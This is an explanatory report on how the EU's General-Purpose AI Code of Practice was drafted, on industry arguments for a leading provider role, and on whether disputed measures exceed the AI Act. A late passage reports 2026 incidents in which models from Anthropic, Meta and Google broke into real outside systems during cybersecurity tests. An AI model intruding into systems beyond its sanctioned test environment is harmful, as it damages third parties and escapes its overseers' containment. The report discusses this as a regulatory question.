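# The technology industry's case for letting AI providers lead the drafting of EU AI Act codes and guidance

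## How the EU's AI Code of Practice was written and what legal weight it has

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows developers of large AI models how to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025. More than 1,000 companies, researchers, rightsholders and civil society organisations gave them input, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

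During the drafting of the Code, technology companies and their trade associations argued that the firms bound by the rules should have the strongest voice in writing them. They also complained that the drafts demanded things the Act does not require. Campaign groups replied that these firms already had too much influence, and some saw regulatory capture, in which companies steer rule-making to serve their own interests over the public's. To judge these complaints, readers need to know what the Act requires, how much it leaves to the Code, and what a company gains by signing.

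### What the Act requires of model providers

The rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, typically large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. As a rough test, the European Commission looks for a model that can generate language, images or video and was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations), though a model can meet this test without being GPAI, or be GPAI without meeting it. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. A company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system is a downstream provider, and it depends on the original provider to learn what the model can and cannot do.

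Providers have four main duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. They must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly for respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

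Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for a GPAI model. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation. *Article 55* also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

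Much of this wording is vague. The Act requires evaluations to reflect "the state of the art" and cybersecurity to be "adequate", but it doesn't specify which tests a company must run, how often to repeat them, or how low a risk must be before the company can release a model. Whoever fills in those details has considerable power over how much compliance costs.

### Why the detail sits in a code

Gustavo Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) recounts that the Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and that legislators added obligations after the models had attracted wide attention. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed untested statutory norms for these models and argued for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The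 final Act draws on both approaches, setting binding duties in general terms and relying on a code to spell them out.

The arrangement is a form of co-regulation, in which the regulated companies help write detailed rules under a law. It is also temporary, because providers may use a code only until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards, the Act's long-term instrument, are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The rationale for codes, given in Recital 116 of the Act's preamble, is that they should reflect the state of the art and take account of diverse perspectives.

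Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The codes should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, identify the types of systemic risk, and set out measures for managing those risks in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drafting, while other groups may "support" it, a difference in wording that matters to the industry's case. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could set common rules itself through a binding implementing act. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had to compare them with whatever the Commission might write instead, as well as with the text of the Act alone.

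The AI Office itself drew up the template for the public summary of training content, which providers must use whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission also wrote guidelines on the scope of the rules, after a public consultation in April and May 2025. They cover, among other things, when a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider in its own right, which normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

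### What signing changes

A provider that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator starts by assuming that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. The Code has less force. A signatory (a provider that has committed to follow the Code or one of its chapters) may rely on it "to demonstrate compliance", which is a recognised way to make its case but does not guarantee success. Providers that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act, and those that use neither route must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

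In practice, signing the Code mostly affects how the European Commission scrutinises a provider. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. It expects other providers to report their own measures and explain why these suffice, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. These providers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. A signatory may withdraw at any time. It may also opt out of a chapter, but must then prove compliance on that subject by other means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently.

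The Commission says the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. Formally this seems right, since no company breaks the law merely by declining to sign. But the suggested gap analysis makes the Code a point of comparison even for companies that reject it, so a measure that goes beyond the Act could raise expectations for everyone. Calling the Code voluntary does not settle whether any of its measures go beyond the Act.

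The Commission may also give a code stronger legal status by approving it through an implementing act, which gives it "general validity" across the EU. A committee of national experts can reject such an act by qualified majority, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025). The AI Act does not specify what general validity would mean for a provider that had not signed the code.

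### From the call for participants to the final text

The European AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, downstream providers, other industry bodies, civil society and rightsholder organisations, and academics and other independent experts. Providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU, and organisations had to appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. Those who qualified formed a plenary that met online and divided into four working groups. They could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. Providers would also meet the experts in charge at provider workshops, which were closed to the other participants, and the AI Office promised to circulate minutes.

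The AI Office chose 13 independent experts through the same call to serve as chairs and vice-chairs (the "chairs" from here on). Their names appear in the AI Office's announcement, reprinted in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Working group | Subject | Chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
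| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures to reduce systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Most of the 13 were computer scientists or researchers on AI governance, and the two responsible for copyright were law professors. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the announcement lists no current post at a model provider for any of the 13. Their task was to combine participants' submissions into drafts. The call asked for a final text that reflected the submissions as far as possible while implementing the law convincingly. The chairs could therefore adopt a measure even if some participants objected,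 including the companies that would have to apply it.

The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, and that the AI Office had by then received almost 430 responses to a public consultation. A first workshop with providers followed on 23 October. The chairs based their first draft on the consultation and that workshop, and the Commission published the draft on 14 November. Participants had until 28 November to comment, and they sent 354 written submissions, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

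That second draft appeared on 19 December, and written comments were due by 15 January, so much of the comment period fell over the holidays. The chairs had reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures, and added preliminary examples of performance indicators. They planned to publish a third draft in the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March. It contained 18 commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025): two for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Comments closed on 30 March.

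The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. The chairs missed that date, and the final version came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. By then, according to the European Commission, the process had involved over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. These totals indicate a broad process but not whose comments changed the text.

The final Code has three separately authored chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, to use web crawlers that obey machine-readable instructions from website owners. Both are open to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers who sign it commit to adopt a framework for identifying risks, decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable,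 and mitigate risks above those levels. The final Code has 12 commitments, down from 18 earlier in the drafting, with 40 measures beneath them.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, which summarises the Commission's opinion, notes that the final text had no formal performance indicators and that the Commission considered its reporting commitments sufficient for the time being. The legal duties that the Code covers took effect the next day. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have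 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The companies, associations and campaign groups

Much of the industry case came from two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and DigitalEurope. The CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, is an international association of technology and communications companies with a Brussels arm, CCIA Europe. DigitalEurope has a broader base. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *About us*, its members include 109 large corporations and 41 national trade associations, and it represents over 45,000 businesses. Only a small fraction of those businesses can be providers of GPAI models, so the association also represents many firms interested in the Code as customers or downstream providers.

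Google, which provides the Gemini models, and Meta, which provides the Llama models, also took part in the debate under their own names. Google criticized the Code but signed it, while Meta refused to sign. Both companies belong to CCIA Europe, so a statement from the association and one from either company are not independent evidence of what the industry as a whole thought.

The most detailed criticism of industry influence came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying of the EU institutions, and LobbyControl, a German organisation that campaigns for transparency and limits on lobbying. Neither specialises in AI safety. Their concern was access to the people drafting the rules. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that other parts of civil society shared this complaint.

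## The argument that providers should lead the drafting

CCIA Europe thought model providers' views should count for more in the drafting of the Code, while campaign groups thought providers had too much access to the people writing it. *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), a study CCIA Europe commissioned from two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, made the fullest statement of the industry case. According to the association's announcement of 4 September, *Designing the AI Act Code of Practice* (2024), the study concluded that providers have "to play a key role" in the drafting.

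Padova and Thess wanted the AI Office to run the drafting of the Code and hear from other groups, but to give providers "a stronger position", with more opportunities to contribute and more weight for their contributions. They based their case on the wording of the Act and on providers' legal responsibility, technical knowledge and freedom to ignore the Code. Some of these arguments support more influence than others.

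### The wording of Article 56(3)

The legal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office may invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of codes.
2. Civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process".
3. Participating in the drawing-up is a stronger role than supporting the process.
4. Therefore the input of providers should weigh more than the input of others.

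The quotations are accurate but incomplete. Under Article 56, the AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models", together with "relevant national competent authorities". The invitation is optional, and providers share the stronger role with the public bodies that apply the Act in each member state. The supporting group is "Civil society organisations, industry, academia and other relevant stakeholders", including downstream providers and independent experts. CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope represent industry but do not provide models. If the provision ranks comments by group, the associations' comments rank with those of Corporate Europe Observatory, below those of Google and Meta.

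Drawing up a document still plausibly means more than supporting the process. Recital 116 supports this reading, since it requires the AI Office to consult civil society only "where appropriate". The argument is weaker when it infers from providers' stronger role that their views should carry greater weight. Article 56(3) covers who may take part but contains no rule for settling disagreements among them. The closest thing to such a rule is Article 56(4), which requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that take "due account" of the needs of all interested groups, including the people the models affect. Due account need not mean equal weight, but a provider who wants more weight on some question needs a better reason than the wording of the Act.

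A strict version of the industry reading, in which only the first group may draw up a code, would also imply too much. It would mean that the 13 independent experts the AI Office appointed to write the Code should not have done so, because independent experts belong to the supporting group. It would also give national authorities as good a claim to draft the Code as any company. Padova and Thess did not argue for this strict version.

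CCIA Europe later restated the provision more strongly than its own lawyers had. Its press release *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2024), about a meeting at which Padova spoke, states that providers "should" participate and that others "only" may support. The word "should" turns the AI Office's discretion over providers' participation into something close to a right of the companies, and the press release omits the national authorities. The association added that the providers' small share of participants, 5% by its count, already risked contradicting the Act, although the Act sets no share for any group.

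In practice, the AI Office offered providers extra meetings because of this distinction. In its call for participants, it described providers as the "main addressees" of the Code and offered them workshops with the chairs, but it invited every group to take part in drawing up the Code. The European Commission used the same inclusive wording in its invitation for the next code, on marking AI-generated content, although that code implements a different article.

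In July 2024 a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped draft the Act, sent a letter objecting to what they understood as a Commission plan to involve only providers at first. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they feared that providers would define practices "on their own terms". Commissioner Thierry Breton answered that participation would be based on an open call, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). The letter counts against Padova and Thess's claim that the legislative design "clearly indicates" a stronger position for providers. It doesn't settle what the Act means, however, and the reported plan suggests that a provider-first reading had some appeal inside the Commission.

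### Responsibility for compliance

Padova and Thess also suggest why the legislators might have wanted the distinction. The Code specifies duties that providers will have to carry out. A party's position in the drafting should match its responsibilities under the law, so providers should have the stronger position. A company that faces fines has a good claim to be heard on what the regulator will expect of it, and it will be harmed if a badly drafted measure exposes its trade secrets.

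A badly drafted measure harms others too. If the Code accepts weak safety tests and a model then contributes to a large-scale harm, the public suffers. Downstream providers have to work with whatever documentation they receive, and rightsholders depend on the copyright policies that the Code recommends. If those who bear the consequences of a rule should have a say in it, then all of these groups should, and the argument is not a reason to put providers first.

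The Act leaves open how much systemic risk may remain, and Padova and Thess themselves call the providers' obligations "extremely vague". Whoever supplies the detail therefore also decides part of how much protection the public gets. This weakens a possible defence of the industry position, that Parliament and the member states weighed the interests at stake when they adopted the Act and left only the implementation to the Code. The argument from responsibility works best for measures that mainly affect a provider's internal organisation, such as the format of a document, and has little force for measures that determine the risks other people face.

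### Technical knowledge

General-purpose AI is new and changes quickly. Few companies develop it, partly because training requires so much data. The AI Office had existed only since May 2024, and that summer it still had to recruit many of its planned 140 staff. Padova and Thess conclude from these premises that providers are "best situated to provide input on workable and effective implementing rules".

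Padova and Thess apply the point to how detailed the Code should be. A very general code would give companies little practical guidance, while a very specific one might not suit providers' different ways of working and would need frequent revision as the technology changed. They therefore recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each obligation, taking "the utmost account" of providers' experience.

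This is probably the best of the four arguments. Outsiders often don't know how a company runs its internal tests, which records it keeps, or how long repeating an evaluation would delay a release. Without this information, drafters may write a measure that nobody can comply with, or one that companies can satisfy without making their models safer.

But knowing what is feasible is different from deciding how much risk is acceptable. A provider may know better than anyone whether a test can detect a dangerous capability and what the test costs. That expertise gives it no special authority to decide whether other people should have to accept the release of a model that still carries some chance of serious harm. The provider also has a commercial interest in that decision.

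Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that the code's third draft had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and mitigate various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers could usefully explain how reliable such assessments are, but whether the public is entitled to them is a political and legal question.

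The two questions overlap, because a risk threshold cannot protect anyone if nobody can measure it. That is a good reason to consult providers while drafting the threshold, but not to let them choose it.

Because the AI Office is inexperienced, it badly needs information from companies, but it is also poorly placed to notice when a company exaggerates the difficulty of a measure. Independent researchers can check some of these claims, which is a reason to give them a substantial role alongside the providers.

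### The freedom to ignore the Code

The last argument is that, because the Code is voluntary, providers will rely on their own in-house solutions if it looks unworkable. A code that few providers use would fail in its purpose, so Padova and Thess conclude that both the drafting process and the text need to appeal to providers.

Trade associations repeated the warning as the drafts appeared. CCIA Europe responded to the second draft in December with *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), which said developers' adherence was "seriously at risk". In May, EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, published a joint industry statement warning that the text could "deter participation" if it was not changed.

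This prediction was reasonable, and Meta did eventually refuse to sign. But the freedom to refuse also gives providers bargaining power. A company can call a measure unworkable and threaten to stay out even if it could comply at moderate cost, and the drafters will struggle to tell this from a real practical problem. The European AI Office even planned to give providers an opportunity to use this leverage at the closing plenary, where they could say whether they envisaged using the Code. Civil society groups and rightsholders lacked this leverage because they would not be signatories.

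The threat had limits, because the Commission could impose its own rules through an implementing act if the Code failed altogether, and companies had reason to dislike that route. In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE complained about a different part of the Act, saying that implementing acts offer "very limited opportunities for industry consultation and co-design". A breakdown in the talks would also have hurt the Commission, which would have had to write detailed rules at short notice.

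Industry got some of what it asked for in the final Code, judging by the reaction of the Business Software Alliance (BSA). BSA (2025) welcomed the Code as more flexible and saw some of its concerns "partially addressed", including the protection of trade secrets. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued the same day, still called the burden disproportionate. BSA's reaction doesn't show whether the chairs found industry's arguments convincing or worried about losing signatories.

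The incentive argument also leaves open whether the Commission should make the Code attractive by asking less of signatories or by offering them more, such as simpler supervision. Padova and Thess's first recommendation, "an effective incentive" to take part, is compatible with either approach.

### What earlier EU codes show

Padova and Thess support their case with the EU's earlier experiments in co-regulation, which they call "ambivalent". Their positive example is the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, which online platforms, other technology companies and the advertising industry designed and agreed on. A 2020 study for the Commission concluded that it had "produced positive results". Their negative example is the codes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. By August 2024 they had found only two approved transnational codes, both for cloud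 services, and six national ones. They suggest that high costs and a "tortuous" approval process may explain the small number.

The disinformation code is weak evidence for letting industry lead the drafting. Even if the code worked, that does not show it worked because industry wrote it, and Padova and Thess do not compare it with a similar code written by someone else. The code also needed strengthening in 2022.

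The GDPR example arguably counts against letting providers lead the drafting. Industry bodies, one of them an association of cloud infrastructure providers, submitted both transnational codes, so leaving the initiative to industry did not produce many codes. The explanation for the small number also relies on old evidence. The word "tortuous" comes from a study of the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and the other work that Padova and Thess cite on costs dates from 2013, before the EU adopted the GDPR. The examples do make plausible the more modest point that companies lose interest when a procedure is slow and expensive.

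### Consultants and deadlines

Much of the complaint was about procedure. In July 2024, Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that external consultants would manage the drafting. Padova and Thess objected that the consultants were "neither directly accountable nor mandated under the AI Act". Article 56(1) assigns the task of facilitating the codes to the AI Office, which would also have to enforce the rules. Padova and Thess acknowledged that the Commission had used a university professor as a "broker" for the disinformation code, but pointed out that no legislation had assigned that task to a public body.

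At the October roundtable, Padova accepted administrative help and warned only against outsourcing core responsibilities. The AI Office had described the contractor's role as logistical support for the chairs. If that description was accurate, most of the objection does not apply. Euronews (2025) reported that campaign groups also attacked the use of consultancies, but over the firms' alleged conflicts of interest. The concern about accountability is also hard to reconcile with a leading role for providers, who are no more accountable to the public than a consultancy is.

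The complaint about time is better supported. Padova and Thess had asked for clear milestones and enough time for companies to coordinate internally. In December 2024 CCIA Europe protested that stakeholders had received "only 10 days" to review the first draft, and that it was unclear how anyone had reviewed hundreds of responses within two weeks. The comment period lasted 14 calendar days, or ten working days, so CCIA Europe's first figure is right only in working days. The second draft followed three weeks later, not two, though the chairs also needed part of that time to write and edit.

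Three weeks is still very little time for 354 written submissions. The AI Office had announced the two-week comment periods in July, but participants had only those two weeks to read and comment on a long technical text. The short deadlines affected every participant, and probably small organisations more than companies with large legal departments. They are a reason to give everyone more time, but have no obvious bearing on whose comments should count most.

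Industry associations kept complaining about timing after they had stopped arguing about who should draft the codes. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) objected that the code on marking AI-generated content would arrive shortly before the rules applied, and asked for a 12-month grace period. None of its eight recommendations concerned who should write codes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) made a similar request the following month.

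### DigitalEurope's view of industry's role

DigitalEurope does not say in its published positions on industry's role who should have drafted the General-Purpose AI Code, so CCIA Europe's argument cannot be assumed to be the view of both associations. In its June 2025 paper, DigitalEurope proposed an Industry Advisory Council that the AI Office would have to consult on the Act's implementation. The council would cover the whole AI value chain, so providers of general-purpose models would be one group among several. It would be in addition to the Act's existing Advisory Forum, where DigitalEurope expected industry to have few seats alongside civil society and academia.

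In the same paper, DigitalEurope saw a potential conflict of interest in one body both writing guidance and enforcing it, and proposed making the AI Office independent of the Commission. Padova and Thess, by contrast, wanted the Office to lead the drafting partly because it would enforce the result.

DigitalEurope did want industry to lead on technical standards and data sharing. Its *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) defended an "industry-led European standardisation system" against specifications the Commission would adopt itself. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) called for "codes of conduct developed by industry" to replace mandatory data sharing under the Data Act, a separate EU law, and for the Commission to recognise the codes afterwards. This proposal would give companies more control over the text than Padova and Thess sought for model providers.

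## The argument that the Code went beyond the AI Act

The industry argued that the drafts, and later the final Code, went beyond the AI Act. This is easier to test than claims about who deserved more influence, because anyone can compare the Act with the published texts.

### The charge

In December 2024, CCIA Europe wrote that the second draft of the Code revived ideas EU legislators had "explicitly rejected", and that the Code could become an "undemocratic vehicle" for overturning their decisions. It cited mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. The second example is weak because under Article 56(5) of the Act, reporting commitments should reflect differences in providers' size and capacity.

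The following spring, the association gave a longer list in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project. It said the third draft contained measures with "no legal basis in the AI Act", including external assessments, new opt-out protocols for copyright, and duties during model development. In July, CCIA Europe said key measures in the final Code still went beyond the Act's scope.

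Google and Microsoft took similar complaints to the German government. Google Germany's two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticised the second draft for "scope creep", particularly on copyright and third-party risk assessment. It also objected to the draft's key performance indicators, which the chairs then dropped, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Lobbyregister (2025), Germany's public register of lobbying, shows that Google sent the paper to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry a more detailed paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, on 8 April, according to its own Lobbyregister entry. That paper went through individual measures and proposed new wording for many of them.

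Ten associations, including CCIA Europe but not DigitalEurope, repeated the charge in May in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. Meta gave it as a reason for refusing to sign the Code. As Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said the Code contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not name them.

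### Four disputed measures

A measure that spells out something the Act requires in vaguer terms is a fair reading of the Act, but one that a provider could skip and still comply with the Act under any reasonable reading is a new duty. New duties are not automatically unlawful, because under Article 56, codes should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. But they are hard to justify in a document meant to show how to comply with the Act.

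The table compares four disputed measures, with copyright split into three parts.

| Measure | AI Act | Drafts | What industry wanted | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External assessment | Evaluate models; internal or external testing "as appropriate" | Outside assessment before and after release | Encourage it, but do not require it | Required before release, with two exceptions; outside access after release |
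| Copyright: datasets | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Check how third parties collected the data | Only "reasonable efforts" (Google) | No such check |
| Copyright: opt-outs | Identify and respect opt-outs | Obey robots.txt; "best efforts" on other protocols | Only robots.txt and developed standards (Microsoft) | Obey robots.txt and other accepted protocols |
| Copyright: complaints | No mention | Accept complaints from rightsholders | No such mechanism (CCIA Europe) | Accept complaints and act on them |
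| Model development | Assess risks from development; pre-market research and testing exempt | Early report on each model's risks | Remove the early report | Checks during development; no early report on each model |
| Near misses | Report serious incidents | Track and report near misses too | Make reporting voluntary | Use them in risk assessment; no separate reports |

#### External assessment

Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must conduct them. Recital 114 mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which Microsoft took to mean that providers may choose. The legislative history gives this reading some support, since Parliament's 2023 negotiating position called for model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" and the final article does not. However, dropping a phrase in a compromise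 is weaker than the explicit rejection CCIA Europe described.

The chairs' first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) made external assessment a separate commitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft made external assessment harder to avoid than the second had, but the German think tank cep complained in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the draft severely restricted external audits.

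The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires external evaluation in addition to the provider's own, with two exceptions. A provider may skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The think tank interface had proposed a similar exception after a four-week search.

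The Code's external testing requirement is a new duty, because the Act leaves room for a provider to show that its internal testing is good enough and the Code does not. The Code's defenders can argue that external testing is "appropriate" for the most capable models because a provider has a commercial interest in favourable results. Microsoft would have encouraged external assessment where a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The Code's exceptions roughly match the conditions about risk and availability, so the main remaining disagreement is whether a company with strong internal expertise may skip external testing.

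The Act offers even less basis for the commitment that applies after release. Signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations and any available record of its reasoning. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

Microsoft also argued that there were too few qualified assessors and that the science was immature. Developments in 2026 weaken this practical objection. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information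 and ask for publication delays.

These arrangements show that at least two leading providers can give outsiders deep access while protecting their secrets. They are voluntary, though, and are not evidence of what the Act requires. METR's presence at both companies suggests that the pool of trusted evaluators is still small.

#### Copyright

Google complained that the second draft required unclear due diligence on datasets and asked for a standard of "reasonable efforts". *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) used that standard. Under the draft, a signatory using data that someone else had scraped would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler had obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may visit. The measure did not require checking individual works.

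That version was a fair reading of the Act, because a policy to comply with copyright law would be incomplete if it ignored data acquired from others. The chairs nevertheless removed the measure. The final Copyright chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says only that copyright law continues to apply to such data.

CCIA Europe's criticism of the third draft's opt-out rules was partly wrong. The association said rightsholders could "unilaterally impose" new protocols without AI developers. But under the draft, any protocol other than robots.txt had to come from a cross-industry standard-setting process or win general agreement in discussions that included AI providers. Rightsholders could still opt out in any appropriate manner, but the EU's copyright directive already gave them that right.

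The final copyright chapter drops the words "best efforts" and commits signatories to identify and comply with accepted protocols. This is stricter than the third draft but closer to the law. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that the legal duty to respect opt-outs is absolute, so a company could make its best efforts and still infringe copyright. The final wording is a fair reading of the law, although the process for agreeing new protocols remains vague.

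The complaints mechanism is a new but modest duty, since Article 53 requires a copyright policy but doesn't mention complaints. The third draft let signatories refuse complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive. The final text requires them to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

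CCIA Europe was therefore right that this part had become more demanding, but wrong to say that the chapter contained new "specific requirements for search engines". Signatories that run search engines are only "encouraged" to ensure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a website's indexing, and the third draft had similar language.

The chairs also changed the measure on infringing outputs. Under the third draft, providers would have had to make reasonable efforts to stop models from memorising protected works to the point of repeatedly infringing copyright. According to Communia (2025), an association that defends the public domain, one of the chairs explained that memorisation has no legal definition. The final text instead requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing outputs.

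#### Duties during model development

The Act can be read either way on whether its obligations apply to models still in development. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use, and recital 114 refers to the entire lifecycle. However, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market. CCIA Europe objected that many models in development never reach the market.

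Microsoft objected most to the adequacy assessment that the Code's third draft required for each model. Providers would have had to report capability forecasts, potential risks and mitigation plans within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model posed systemic risk. Microsoft said that training would usually still be under way at that point, so the results would be incomplete and misleading.

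The final Code has no such assessment. Instead, signatories must have a general safety framework in place by the same deadline, and at least two weeks before release. They must also run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's lifecycle and continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. The full model report is normally due by release.

Whether the Act requires these remaining measures is unclear. A provider must evaluate a model before releasing it, so some duties must apply during development. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define the lifecycle broadly, as beginning at the start of the main pre-training run, but they do not reconcile this with the exemption in Article 2(8).

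The question became practical in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

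The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. It also reported that some lawyers argued the research exemption put such testing outside the Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly that month.

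The lawyers' argument is plausible, but the exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so it may not cover tests of a model the company already sells. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", although the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

The incidents weaken CCIA Europe's objection as a matter of policy, since a model can harm outsiders without reaching the market. But they do not show that the legislators wrote a rule to cover that harm.

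#### Near misses

The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Article 55 covers only serious incidents, so Microsoft was right to call the third draft's requirement to report near misses a new duty.

The final Code largely removed it. A signatory reporting a serious incident must include any related patterns it has found, which may involve data on near misses, but it does not have to report a near miss on its own. Signatories must still consider near misses when identifying risks, and a near miss may require them to update their safety framework or their report on a model. This is a fair reading of the duty to assess risks, since a company that ignored near misses would not be assessing its risks properly.

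### The opposite charge

In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that the third draft required too little. Their letter, which Fortune published in full, concerned the list of systemic risks. The first draft included large-scale disinformation, which the second replaced with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. The third moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights, including discrimination, to a list for "potential consideration".

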